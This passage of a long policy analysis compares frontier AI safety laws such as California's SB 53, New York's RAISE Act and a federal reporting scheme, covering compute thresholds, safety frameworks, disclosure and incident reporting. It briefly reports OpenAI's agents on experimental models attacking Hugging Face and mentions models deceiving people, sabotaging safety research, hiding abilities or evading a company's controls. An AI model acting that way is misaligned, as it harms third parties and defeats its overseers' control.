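CSIS cites Epoch AI, which counted three models above 10^26 operations for May 2026, namely xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26, enough to fall under the EU's heaviest duties but not under SB 53. CSIS concluded that SB 53 would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI. This may be an undercount, because Epoch AI's figures rely on outside estimates for released models, and SB 53 also applies to developers whose models are still in training or are never released.

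On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's internal measurements of its models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reported that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations, and that many had used considerably fewer. It also reported that public estimates had usually been too high rather than too low. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, confirmed that the totals include reinforcement learning.

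In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong discussion thread, the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Kaplan's word "most" leaves room for Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models, to have used more than 10^26 operations. That they did is a guess, but one such model would be enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer. Its revenue would then make it a large frontier developer, with the full set of duties.

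The company's smaller models would still fall outside most of SB 53. The law requires transparency reports only for frontier models, as National Law Review explains, so a Claude model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations would not need one. It encourages but does not require developers to report critical safety incidents involving models below the threshold, according to Gluck. SB 53 could therefore cover a leading developer but not most of the models it sells. A developer with billions of dollars in revenue would have no obligations under the law if none of its models exceeded the threshold.

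Kaplan thinks this could become normal. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan wrote that as AI research becomes more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in a single training run. A developer could then avoid SB 53 by keeping each run just below that threshold and using the rest of its computing power for experiments and synthetic data. Since June 2026, Anthropic, which would have more duties under a lower threshold, has called for one of 10^25 operations for large developers.

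### Startups, now and later

The claim that frontier laws regulate startups has been mostly wrong so far. Under SB 1047, a startup would have become a covered developer only if it spent more than $100 million on computing for one model, or more than $10 million on fine-tuning a covered one. Very few could have afforded either. Startups that build products on other companies' models worried instead about what developers would do to open-weight models if the law made those developers responsible for later versions.

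In July 2025, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a $100 million revenue test to SB 53's definition of a large developer, to avoid overburdening smaller startups. The final law raised the threshold to $500 million. So SB 53 can still cover a startup with less revenue if it trains a model above 10^26 operations, but the startup has only the lighter duties and does not face fines.

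More developers may eventually cross the threshold, since computing keeps getting cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028 between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26. Kaplan's disclosure makes these forecasts look high, because developers are getting frontier performance from smaller runs than outsiders assumed. Still, any company that can afford a run of 10^26 operations will be covered, even if its model is no longer at the frontier. SB 1047's cost test would have avoided this problem by excluding such runs once they cost less than $100 million.

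Trump adviser David Sacks raised the same worry in October 2026 about a bill that he said Anthropic had written and was circulating in Congress. The bill would set the compute threshold at 10^25, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". How far he is right depends on whether the bill also includes a threshold for company size. If its main duties applied only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, as SB 53's do, a lower compute threshold would cover more models from large developers but few startups.

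A revenue threshold can also miss capable developers. A laboratory that has raised billions of dollars from investors but has nothing to sell yet is not a large developer under SB 53, although it could train a model as capable as anyone's.

### Proposed repairs

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes each year to the definition of who is covered, and Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* reproduces the tests the department must weigh. Companies should be able to tell early, preferably before training, whether the law covers them. The definition should be simple to apply, and outsiders should be able to check whether a company is covered. Each alternative to a compute threshold does badly on at least one of these tests.

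**Company spending.** Michigan's bill and the FRONTIER Act both decide who has duties by how much a company spends. This suits the way developers now work because it counts money spent on teacher models, synthetic data and failed experiments. Although a single training run is no longer a good guide to a model's abilities, Kaplan unintentionally supports the approach by calling computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A developer at the frontier will therefore probably have a large total bill, even if no single run is large.

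A company knows its own spending in advance, but outsiders cannot easily verify it, and two companies may classify the same costs differently. A spending threshold would also miss a small company that found a cheap way to build something dangerous. The FRONTIER Act also sets a minimum revenue, so it too omits well-funded laboratories with no product.

**Capability tests.** A law could instead cover any model that scores above a set level on tests of dangerous or general abilities. This threshold is closest to what legislators care about, and it would catch a small, efficient model. But a developer cannot know a model's score before training it, and someone has to test the model before the law can apply to it. The legislature would therefore need another rule for who must run the tests, and that rule would probably be based on spending or computing power.

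The measurement behind a threshold can also miss some abilities or be easy to manipulate. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers pace themselves using pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan replied that this misses everything reinforcement learning adds. According to 凤凰网, GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 scores 142.5 on Anthropic's index and GPT-4o scores 127. A developer facing a limit could also make its loss look worse at almost no cost, because customers do not pay for a good loss figure, but it would have to sell a worse product or lie to lower its score on a broad index of abilities. Pachocki and Kaplan were discussing voluntary limits, but a legal threshold would give developers the same incentive.

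**Designation by an agency.** The EU AI Office's power to add smaller models largely answers Newsom's objection about them. According to Phillips-Robins and Singer, an early version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general adopt a different threshold, such as one based on cost or benchmark results. Another version, quoted by CSIS, would only have had the attorney general report to the Legislature if smaller developers might pose substantial catastrophic risk, and would have required a new law before they could count as large developers. Neither provision was enacted. Designation gives a company less warning than a fixed threshold does, and gives officials discretion they might use unfairly. The agency also has to find out that a small model is dangerous, which is difficult when its developer has no duty to report anything.

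**Regular updating.** A legislature could change the number in a compute threshold over time, but it would have reasons both to raise and to lower it. It might raise the number because cheaper computing brings a growing number of ordinary companies above 10^26 operations, or lower it because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing. Reason Foundation says that algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using half the computing after 16 months and a tenth after about four and a half years. Kaplan's figures suggest that recent progress has been faster.

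Kumar and Manning consider a threshold that rises with the largest training run to date, covering every model within a factor of ten of it. They forecast that it would capture a steady 14 to 16 models a year. That would keep the number of covered models manageable, but a developer would need to know the size of its rivals' largest runs, which they rarely publish. One enormous run could also raise the threshold enough to exempt every other developer.

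The most practical design would probably cover companies based on their spending, with no minimum revenue, and apply the duties to all of their most capable models. An agency could also designate the occasional small developer. A few startups might still object, but they would be covered automatically only if they spent on the scale of frontier laboratories.

California could consider such a change soon. The Department of Technology's first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, less than a month after Kaplan's disclosure, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The department can only advise, so any new definition would need a new law. Newsom has moved well beyond the position in his veto message. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (November 2026)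 recommends baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow". If the Legislature took that literally, it would also cover the startups that SB 53 leaves out.

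## Publishing safety frameworks and model reports

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to tell the public how they manage catastrophic risk, to do what they have said, and to publish a report with each new frontier model. New York and Illinois have copied this duty closely. It is lighter than most of the others because developers don't need anyone's permission to release a model. Some critics think it exposes secrets, punishes companies over paperwork or violates free speech, while others think a company can satisfy it by saying almost nothing.

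### What SB 53 requires

The full statute is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation. A frontier AI framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten matters:

- following national, international and industry standards
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing whether a model has reached them
- applying safeguards based on those tests
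- reviewing the tests and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
- using outsiders to assess risks and safeguards
- updating the framework
- protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure through internal governance that staff follow these processes
- managing the risks of internal use, including a model that gets around oversight

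The developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards. It must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it makes a new or substantially modified frontier model available to outsiders. The report must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, along with a website and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and any other steps taken under the framework. A developer can put this information in the system card or model card that it already publishes. A model that the company uses only internally needs no transparency report, however capable it is.

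Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years. They do not have to send that version to the state.

The law bars all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable at the time. This exemption does not cover a large developer's failure to follow its framework, which breaks the law even if the developer never said anything false. The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation,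 depending on severity.

The RAISE Act mainly adds some power for New York's financial regulator to write more detailed rules. Under the EU Code of Practice, developers send their frameworks and model reports to the AI Office and publish summaries only where needed. The regulator therefore learns more than in California, but the public may learn less. The FRONTIER Act would also require publication, but would back it with outside audits.

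### Trade secrets and help for attackers

xAI has made the trade-secret objection in court, though against a different California law. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish high-level summaries of their training data. xAI sued in December 2025, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It argued that its datasets are valuable because they are secret. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, explains that xAI bases this claim on the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property without compensation.

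The objection is much weaker against SB 53, which does not require developers to disclose anything about their training data. A rival would learn little of commercial value from a description of how a company tests whether its models can help someone make biological weapons, and the company could redact any part that would reveal something valuable.

A framework could also help attackers, for example by revealing how a company guards its model weights to someone who wants to steal them. Again, the developer can remove such details. Leading developers published frameworks voluntarily, which suggests that they did not consider the danger very great.

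The redaction clause creates another problem because the developer decides what to hide and nobody routinely checks. The attorney general can demand documents in an investigation, but a company may resist. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the company answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Under the EU's approach, the regulator receives the documents directly, which protects secrets without making the company the only judge of what counts as one.

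### Penalties for missing paperwork

A policy analyst for the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, argued that SB 53 "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm" and lacks clear standards. *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes both the analyst and OpenAI, which warned that the bill could become the "CEQA of AI innovation". Opponents of new housing have used CEQA, the California Environmental Quality Act of 1970, to delay projects in court for years.

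A large developer can face a penalty for a missing report even if its model never hurts anyone, but most disclosure laws work this way. A public company that fails to file its accounts breaks the law even if its finances are sound. If California had to wait for tangible harm of the kind SB 53 covers, it could act only after dozens of deaths or a billion dollars in damage. Some violations also involve more than missing paperwork, such as skipping a safety test that the company had promised to run.

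The comparison with CEQA is poor. Neighbors and other private opponents can sue under CEQA, and a project may have to wait for the outcome. Under SB 53, only the attorney general can seek penalties, and developers do not need any official's approval to release a model.

*Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025) says that OpenAI, Meta and Google also lobbied against the bill, and that opponents warned of duplicative reporting. Anthropic supported the bill, saying it would formalize what Anthropic and other developers already did. The extra work is probably small for a company that already publishes detailed model cards.

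The analyst's complaint about unclear standards is better, but it supports a stricter law. To clarify the standards, the legislature or an agency would have to specify which tests developers must run and which safeguards they must use.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment restricts the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that courts apply to disclosure laws:

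| Test | When it applies | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The default when a law dictates what someone says | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest; few laws pass |
| Intermediate scrutiny, from *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | The interest is substantial, and the law directly advances it and goes no further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* review | Required disclosures in commercial speech, though judges disagree on how widely | The disclosure is factual, uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome; most laws pass |

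A law's chances therefore depend heavily on whether judges consider the disclosure commercial speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), X Corp., which runs the social network X, challenged a California law requiring social media companies to report how they moderated content in categories chosen by the state, including hate speech and misinformation. The trial court upheld the law under *Zauderer*. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled that the reports were not commercial speech, applied strict scrutiny and blocked the reporting requirement. It objected that the state was making companies take positions on politically charged topics, but suggested that a state could require them to disclose their existing moderation policies.

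The Ninth Circuit also blocked a California law that made online services report on the risks their products posed to children and how they would reduce them. The court reasoned that companies would have to give opinions about which content was harmful. A frontier AI framework is somewhat like an existing policy, which would help California defend SB 53, although SB 53 also requires companies without a framework to write one. The summaries of risk assessments are more like the reports on risks to children.

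In March 2026, in the first ruling on an AI disclosure law, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AB 2013 while xAI's case continues. He found that the law probably regulated commercial speech because, in the passage quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, the disclosures help people decide whether to use a model. But he applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the more lenient *Zauderer* test, and warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later.

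xAI appealed. In Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), an organization that defends free speech explains why it filed a brief in the case. It argues that a few large companies control information about how AI systems work, and that transparency laws help people make informed choices. As of November 28, the Ninth Circuit had not ruled, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

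A November 9 ruling on California's climate disclosure laws may matter more for SB 53. The challengers included the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (Stempel, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*, 2026). According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the Ninth Circuit applied intermediate scrutiny and let the state require companies to report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy. The court applied strict scrutiny to required reports on suppliers' and customers' emissions and on climate-related financial risk, and found both requirements probably unconstitutional. It reasoned that the risk reports would make companies predict an uncertain future and express value judgments on a politically contested subject.

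A developer assessing catastrophic risk is also making predictions, and the trade groups that called the danger "entirely theoretical" in 2024 could argue that the subject is contested. California has good grounds to reply that SB 53 covers the risks of a company's own product, and lets the company choose its methods and conclude that the risk is low. Much of a transparency report is also plainly factual, such as a model's release date or test results. These parts would probably survive a challenge, but the climate ruling casts real doubt on the summaries of risk assessments. If a court struck down the requirement to publish those summaries, SB 53's severability clause would let the rest of the law stand.

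The climate ruling could also leave developers with a law they like less. The court held that regulating emissions directly would have been a less restrictive way for California to reduce them. The equivalent for frontier AI would be to order companies to adopt particular safeguards.

### The incentive to promise less

SB 53 makes a company's own commitments binding, so a company can reduce its risk of violating the law by committing to less. The first public accusation under the law illustrates this problem.

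In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The group said that the framework required safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

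OpenAI answered that it needed those safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said its tests and internal safety advisers had found no such autonomy. It also acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not rule out long-range autonomy, since an earlier, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

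Whoever is right, OpenAI was open to the accusation because its framework named specific safeguards and the risk level that triggered them. If the framework had promised only "appropriate safeguards", the Midas Project would have had little basis for the accusation. Any developer's lawyers could conclude from this that the next version of their framework should be vaguer.

SB 53 somewhat discourages companies from rewriting their frameworks in vaguer terms. A framework must address all ten matters, and a company that weakens one has to justify the change in public. But the company has 30 days to do so, which might let it release a model under weaker commitments before anyone outside knew about them. The good-faith exemption covers only statements, so it doesn't protect a company that made an ambitious promise and narrowly missed it. Extending the exemption to honest attempts to follow a framework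 would make companies less afraid to be specific, but would make violations harder to prove.

A more reliable remedy is a minimum standard, since a company could not then escape a duty by leaving it out of its framework.

### The complaint that the duty is too weak

Supporters of stronger rules criticize the same feature of the law, that companies write their own standards. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) called SB 53 a good first step but "woefully inadequate" as a model for federal law. It complained that nobody systematically verifies whether companies keep their commitments, and that the commitments do not have to be any good. A company could say that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant, or drop a commitment by publishing a new policy. ARI quoted Newsom as saying that the law "does a little, not enough".

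ARI's example of a company that does nothing is probably wrong. SB 53 defines a framework as documented "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so a document without any protocols would not qualify, though one with thin protocols might. ARI also wrote that a company that discovers a substantial catastrophic risk has no duty under SB 53 to reduce it. That is true unless the company's framework commits it to a relevant safeguard, in which case California can penalize the company for failing to apply it.

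Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* rated SB 53 against ten principles on a four-level scale. The law did not reach the top level on any of them. It scored "partial" on three (security, transparency and cooperation), "vague" on five, including safety and accountability, and "absent" on data stewardship and explainability. The analysis concluded that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions" and noted that SB 1047 would have scored higher on several principles.

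That conclusion is a little unfair, since large developers must also publish summaries of their test results. The scores also depend on the choice of principles. For example, SB 53 doesn't cover copyright in training data, but a law about catastrophic risk hardly needs to. The low marks for safety and accountability matter more, because the reasons given include that the law neither bans the release of dangerous models nor requires independent audits.

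Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, writes in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a "barebones" framework that describes its practices in cursory and general terms. He adds that California has no realistic way to make xAI provide as much detail as its competitors typically do. Bullock still thinks the law's light touch is good overall. Tran notes that xAI had been criticized for opaque safety testing and a lack of public reporting before the law took effect, so its framework doesn't prove that SB 53 made companies less candid, and the law may have led xAI to disclose more than it would have voluntarily.

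The weakness of California's law was partly a political choice. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the state weakened the law after lobbying by the technology industry. Before Governor Hochul's amendments, New York's RAISE Act required reasonable safeguards and barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

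Bullock prefers the fix in the draft Great American AI Act, which would let the Commerce Department set the "form, manner, and minimum quality" of frameworks and model reports. He expects that, for practical and constitutional reasons, New York's regulator would have more trouble using its own rulemaking power against software companies based in California. But a federal standard would depend on the officials who wrote it, and Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns.

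Others defend a light duty as a way to learn what a stricter one should contain. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy while trusting companies to design their own risk management. In November 2026, it listed how detailed the frameworks should be as one of the choices California still faced. This defense is reasonable for a young law, but a vague framework produces little of the evidence the state hopes to collect.

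### Enforcement in the first year

By early December 2026, there was no public sign that California had fined anyone under SB 53. When Nolan asked about GPT-5.3-Codex, the attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny any investigation.

The California Attorney General's office became more active after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. It opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. The office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws more broadly.

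In its November lawsuit, California alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, including by claiming to test models under strict control, and that it broke its internal policies. SB 53's publication rules are meant to prevent much the same behavior, but the complaint's title page cites two older laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance. One likely reason is that SB 53 provides only for fines, whereas California also wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices.

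On August 22, OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California to strengthen it. According to *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53* (Goryachev, 2026), the company proposed monitoring frontier models during training and evaluation as well as after release. This would address a gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed. SB 53 requires no transparency report until a developer releases a model to outsiders, and the agents in the attack ran on experimental models.

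## Regular reports to government on training and risk

Governments have also asked developers for regular, confidential reports on what they are training and what their tests have found. The first federal attempt lasted less than fifteen months. Most of the objections to later reporting duties first appeared in the comments on that attempt.

### The federal scheme of 2023 to 2025

Biden's Executive Order 14110, printed in the Federal Register (2023), told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Until the department set its own criteria, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if they learned mainly from biological sequences. Companies had to report:

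- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model weights, and how the company guarded them
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behavior, including help with biological weapons, hacking and self-replication

Anyone with a computing cluster capable of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report its location and computing power. In theory, a cluster of that size could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in under 12 days.

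The department sent companies a compulsory survey in January 2024 and proposed in September to make the reports routine. Under the proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024), a company would email a notice every quarter if it planned a training run or computing cluster above the thresholds in the next six months. The department would reply with questions. The company would have 30 days to answer, then 14 days to supply anything missing or seven days to clarify a complete answer. The department could also ask about matters beyond those in the order.

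The department expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or 83 per quarterly report. Three business groups said this estimate was too low. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) listed the staff who would have to contribute, from red-teamers and infrastructure managers to lawyers and the people who forecast customers' demand for computing. The Chamber wanted annual reports. CCIA (2024), a trade association of computer and internet companies, would have accepted reports every six months, with 60 days to answer questions.

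Critics were probably right that the department underestimated the hours, but the cost would still have been small. Even if the department's figure was ten times too low, each company would have needed fewer than two full-time employees for the work. *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024) reports that, in comments on the proposal, Anthropic asked to report every six months and to have more time to answer, while OpenAI asked for standardized questions and limits on how the government used the answers. Neither company objected to compulsory reporting itself.

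In its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024), the Center for Data Innovation agreed that the government would benefit from the data, but worried about open-source projects in which nobody clearly owns the weights. That problem was mostly hypothetical, since the Commerce Department thought that almost no existing model exceeded the reporting threshold and that only well-funded technology companies could afford to train one that did.

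Other groups thought the proposal asked for too little. The Future of Life Institute's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024) called for broader quarterly reports, a confidential channel for employees and a registry of large collections of chips.

Bullock expected the reporting requirements to last unless the next administration scrapped them. Trump rescinded the order on his first day in office, and the quarterly reports never began.

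### What the newer laws ask for

SB 53 requires a large developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, but the developer does not have to tell the state what it is training. The summaries cover the time before a powerful model's release, when a company may already have been using it for months and which transparency reports miss. The clause, quoted on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, sets a default of every three months but lets the developer choose "another reasonable schedule", so a company could propose the six-monthly or annual reports that the trade groups wanted in 2024.

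New York's RAISE Act includes the same summaries and adds a register. As Gluck describes it, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement with the Department of Financial Services. The statement gives the company's names and addresses, three contacts, and its main owners. A private company must list everyone who has held at least 5% in the past five years, while a public company must list only holders of 50% or more. The company must renew the statement every two years and whenever its ownership or other reported details change. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the annual revenue of any company the requirement covers.

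New York's register lists whom to contact and who might influence a developer, but contains no information about the developer's models. The pending FRONTIER Act combines yearly registration with quarterly summaries of internal use. The Commerce proposal called for much more information than any of these, particularly about future training runs and the protection of weights.

### Whether a wartime law allowed it

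Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to ensure that industry could supply the military. Section 705 lets the president demand information "necessary or appropriate" to administer the act, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Before the reporting rule, administrations had mostly used this power for one-off surveys. Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian advocacy group, called the rule "an inappropriate use of emergency powers" and asked the department to withdraw it.

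Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a Mercatus Center brief, sets out the legal case against the reports. The act lets the president collect information only for its own purposes, which concern the supply of things the country needs for its defense. Earlier presidents used it to speed up an oil pipeline and to obtain ventilators during the pandemic. AI was not in short supply, and Mehra thought the reports would mainly help officials design future regulation. Courts might also apply the major questions doctrine, which makes them reluctant to find that Congress has given the executive branch decisions of great economic or political importance.

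Bullock had answered similar criticisms in October 2024, arguing that the act defines national defense broadly enough to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, and that it doesn't require surveys to end. The government had used the act to supply California with natural gas during the energy crisis of 2000 and 2001. The Commerce Department also gave military reasons, saying that arms manufacturers were building AI into aircraft and missile launchers, so the government needed to know whether the models were reliable and secure.

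Bullock has the better argument on the text of the act. Mehra criticizes the order for vague concerns about ethics and bias, but its reporting clause covered biological weapons, cyberattacks and stolen weights. Mehra also thinks courts would probably let a president make AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries, which is close to what the clause did. The complaint about motive is harder to dismiss, because Bullock, who supported the rule, welcomed it as "an important first step in the regulation of frontier models".

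The revocation left the question undecided. It does not arise for SB 53, the RAISE Act or the FRONTIER Act, because a legislature creates the duty in each case. It would matter again if a president tried to revive the scheme without Congress.

### A target for spies

The Commerce Department called the information it wanted "extremely sensitive", but proposed that companies send their notices by email. SIIA's *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), from a trade association for software and information companies, warned that encrypting an attachment offers little protection if the password arrives in the same inbox. It cited recent breaches of government-held data and asked for an isolated system with strict limits on who could open or copy the reports.

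One of the best objections to the proposal was that the department would have held in one place the secrets that each developer already stores separately. With a single break-in, a foreign government could have learned where American companies kept their largest clusters, how they guarded their weights and which models were best at dangerous tasks.

California has dealt with part of the problem. Companies file through a secure portal, and the law restricts the internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know. The summaries are also less useful to a thief because they do not have to describe clusters or how weights are protected. A summary might still reveal how a model had evaded the company's controls.

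The surest way to protect sensitive information is to collect less of it, but this also limits what the agency can learn. Officials could read the most sensitive records at the company without taking copies. Section 705 already allowed inspections of a company's records and premises.

### Agencies that cannot keep up

CCIA said quarterly reports would force the department to review large amounts of information quickly, and SIIA warned that too much data would make the reports less valuable. But 15 companies reporting quarterly would send only 60 reports a year. Finding people who can judge the quality of a red-team test is harder than handling that volume.

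Bullock answers that an agency develops this skill by collecting the information and working out what it means. That is plausible only if the agency has staff to do the work. New York will charge large developers for the cost of its disclosure program, so the program will not depend entirely on the state budget. California is in a weaker position. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists a duty for the Office of Emergency Services to review developers' incident reports but no such duty for internal-use summaries, so the office could apparently file the summaries without reading them.

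Less frequent reports would reduce companies' work but make the information older. Suppose a company under the Commerce proposal filed its notice on April 15 and discovered a dangerous ability in its model the next day. Its next notice would be due on July 15. If the department sent questions that day, the company could wait until August 14 to answer, nearly four months after the discovery. With the annual reports that the U.S. Chamber wanted, the delay could exceed a year.

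*Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the think tank IAPS, noted that quarterly reports might miss rapid breakthroughs and recommended that the department also request reports between the regular dates. This would be a better use of a small staff than asking everyone for longer reports. Incident reports can cover some of what happens between regular reports, but they may leave out worrying test results, which do not necessarily count as incidents.

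### Several agencies asking the same questions

SIIA asked the Commerce Department to align its questions with those of other governments, including the EU, which was still preparing its Code of Practice. Developers now have more agencies to satisfy. In 2027, a large developer will have to send internal-use summaries to California and New York and model reports to the EU's AI Office. The FRONTIER Act could add federal reports.

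For now, the duplication is modest. New York took most of its wording from SB 53, so a company should be able to write one summary and send it to both states. The EU's reports require separate work because they cover each model in more depth. Duplication would get worse if each agency wrote its own follow-up questions, as the Commerce Department planned to do. Agencies could avoid this by agreeing on a common form, though that would make it harder for any one of them to pursue something unusual.

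### A first step toward licensing

A licensing system would require companies to get the government's permission to train or release a model. An agency that already receives notice of every large training run has much of the information it would need to operate such a system. Americans for Prosperity Foundation warned that the Commerce Department's rule would expand oversight "into areas it lacks clear authority". SIIA asked the department to focus on whether companies had suitable safeguards rather than on a "pause" in development.

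None of the reporting duties lets an agency refuse permission. A company that had notified the Commerce Department could have started training without waiting for an answer. New York's register resembles a license more closely, because operating without a current filing is illegal, but a company only has to file accurate information and pay its share of the costs. It does not have to show that its models are safe.

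Trump's executive order of June 2026 sought the information without requiring developers to get permission. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* reports that developers who volunteer are to give the government access to their models 30 days before release. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), an earlier outline had allowed 90 days, and the final order explicitly prohibits licensing or preclearance requirements. A reporting law could include the same prohibition, although a later legislature could repeal it.

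The fear has some basis, since the FRONTIER Act would combine regular reports with a power to suspend models. But Congress would have to vote for that power, and developers could oppose it without opposing the reports. The reports might help developers if they showed that the risks were low or that existing safeguards worked.

### What the public cannot see

CCIA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted the Commerce Department to exempt the reports from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records, and SIIA asked the department to clarify whether they would be exempt. The department had already promised confidentiality. Section 705 forbids disclosing the information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm the national defense.

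California made a similar choice while amending SB 53. The bill had required developers to publish their assessments of the risks from internal use. According to the Assembly committee, legislators responded to opponents' concerns by moving these assessments into confidential summaries and exempting them from the state's public-records law. Gluck's comparison says that companies must still publish summaries about internal use, but the clause it cites requires them only to send the summaries to the state.

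Outsiders therefore cannot judge either the company or the agency. For example, the public cannot look up whether OpenAI had warned California of such a risk before its agents attacked Hugging Face, or whether anyone at the Office of Emergency Services had read any warning. The office must publish anonymized information about safety incidents every year, starting in 2027, but the law does not require it to publish anything about the internal-use summaries.

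If the summaries were published in full, companies would probably make them blander because rivals, reporters and hackers could read them, and the state would learn less. But California could publish which companies had filed, when they filed, and whether staff had reviewed the reports or asked questions, without revealing anything about a model. New York will publish a list of the developers that have filed disclosure statements. General findings about risk would be harder to anonymize, because there are so few large developers that readers could often guess which one a finding described.

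## Reporting safety incidents

Because a serious accident can happen between quarterly summaries, frontier laws also require developers to report serious incidents within days or hours. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* explains that these reports are meant to let governments step in before an incident grows into a catastrophe. California's rule had its first big test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but state officials concluded that the rule did not apply.

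### From discovery to public summary

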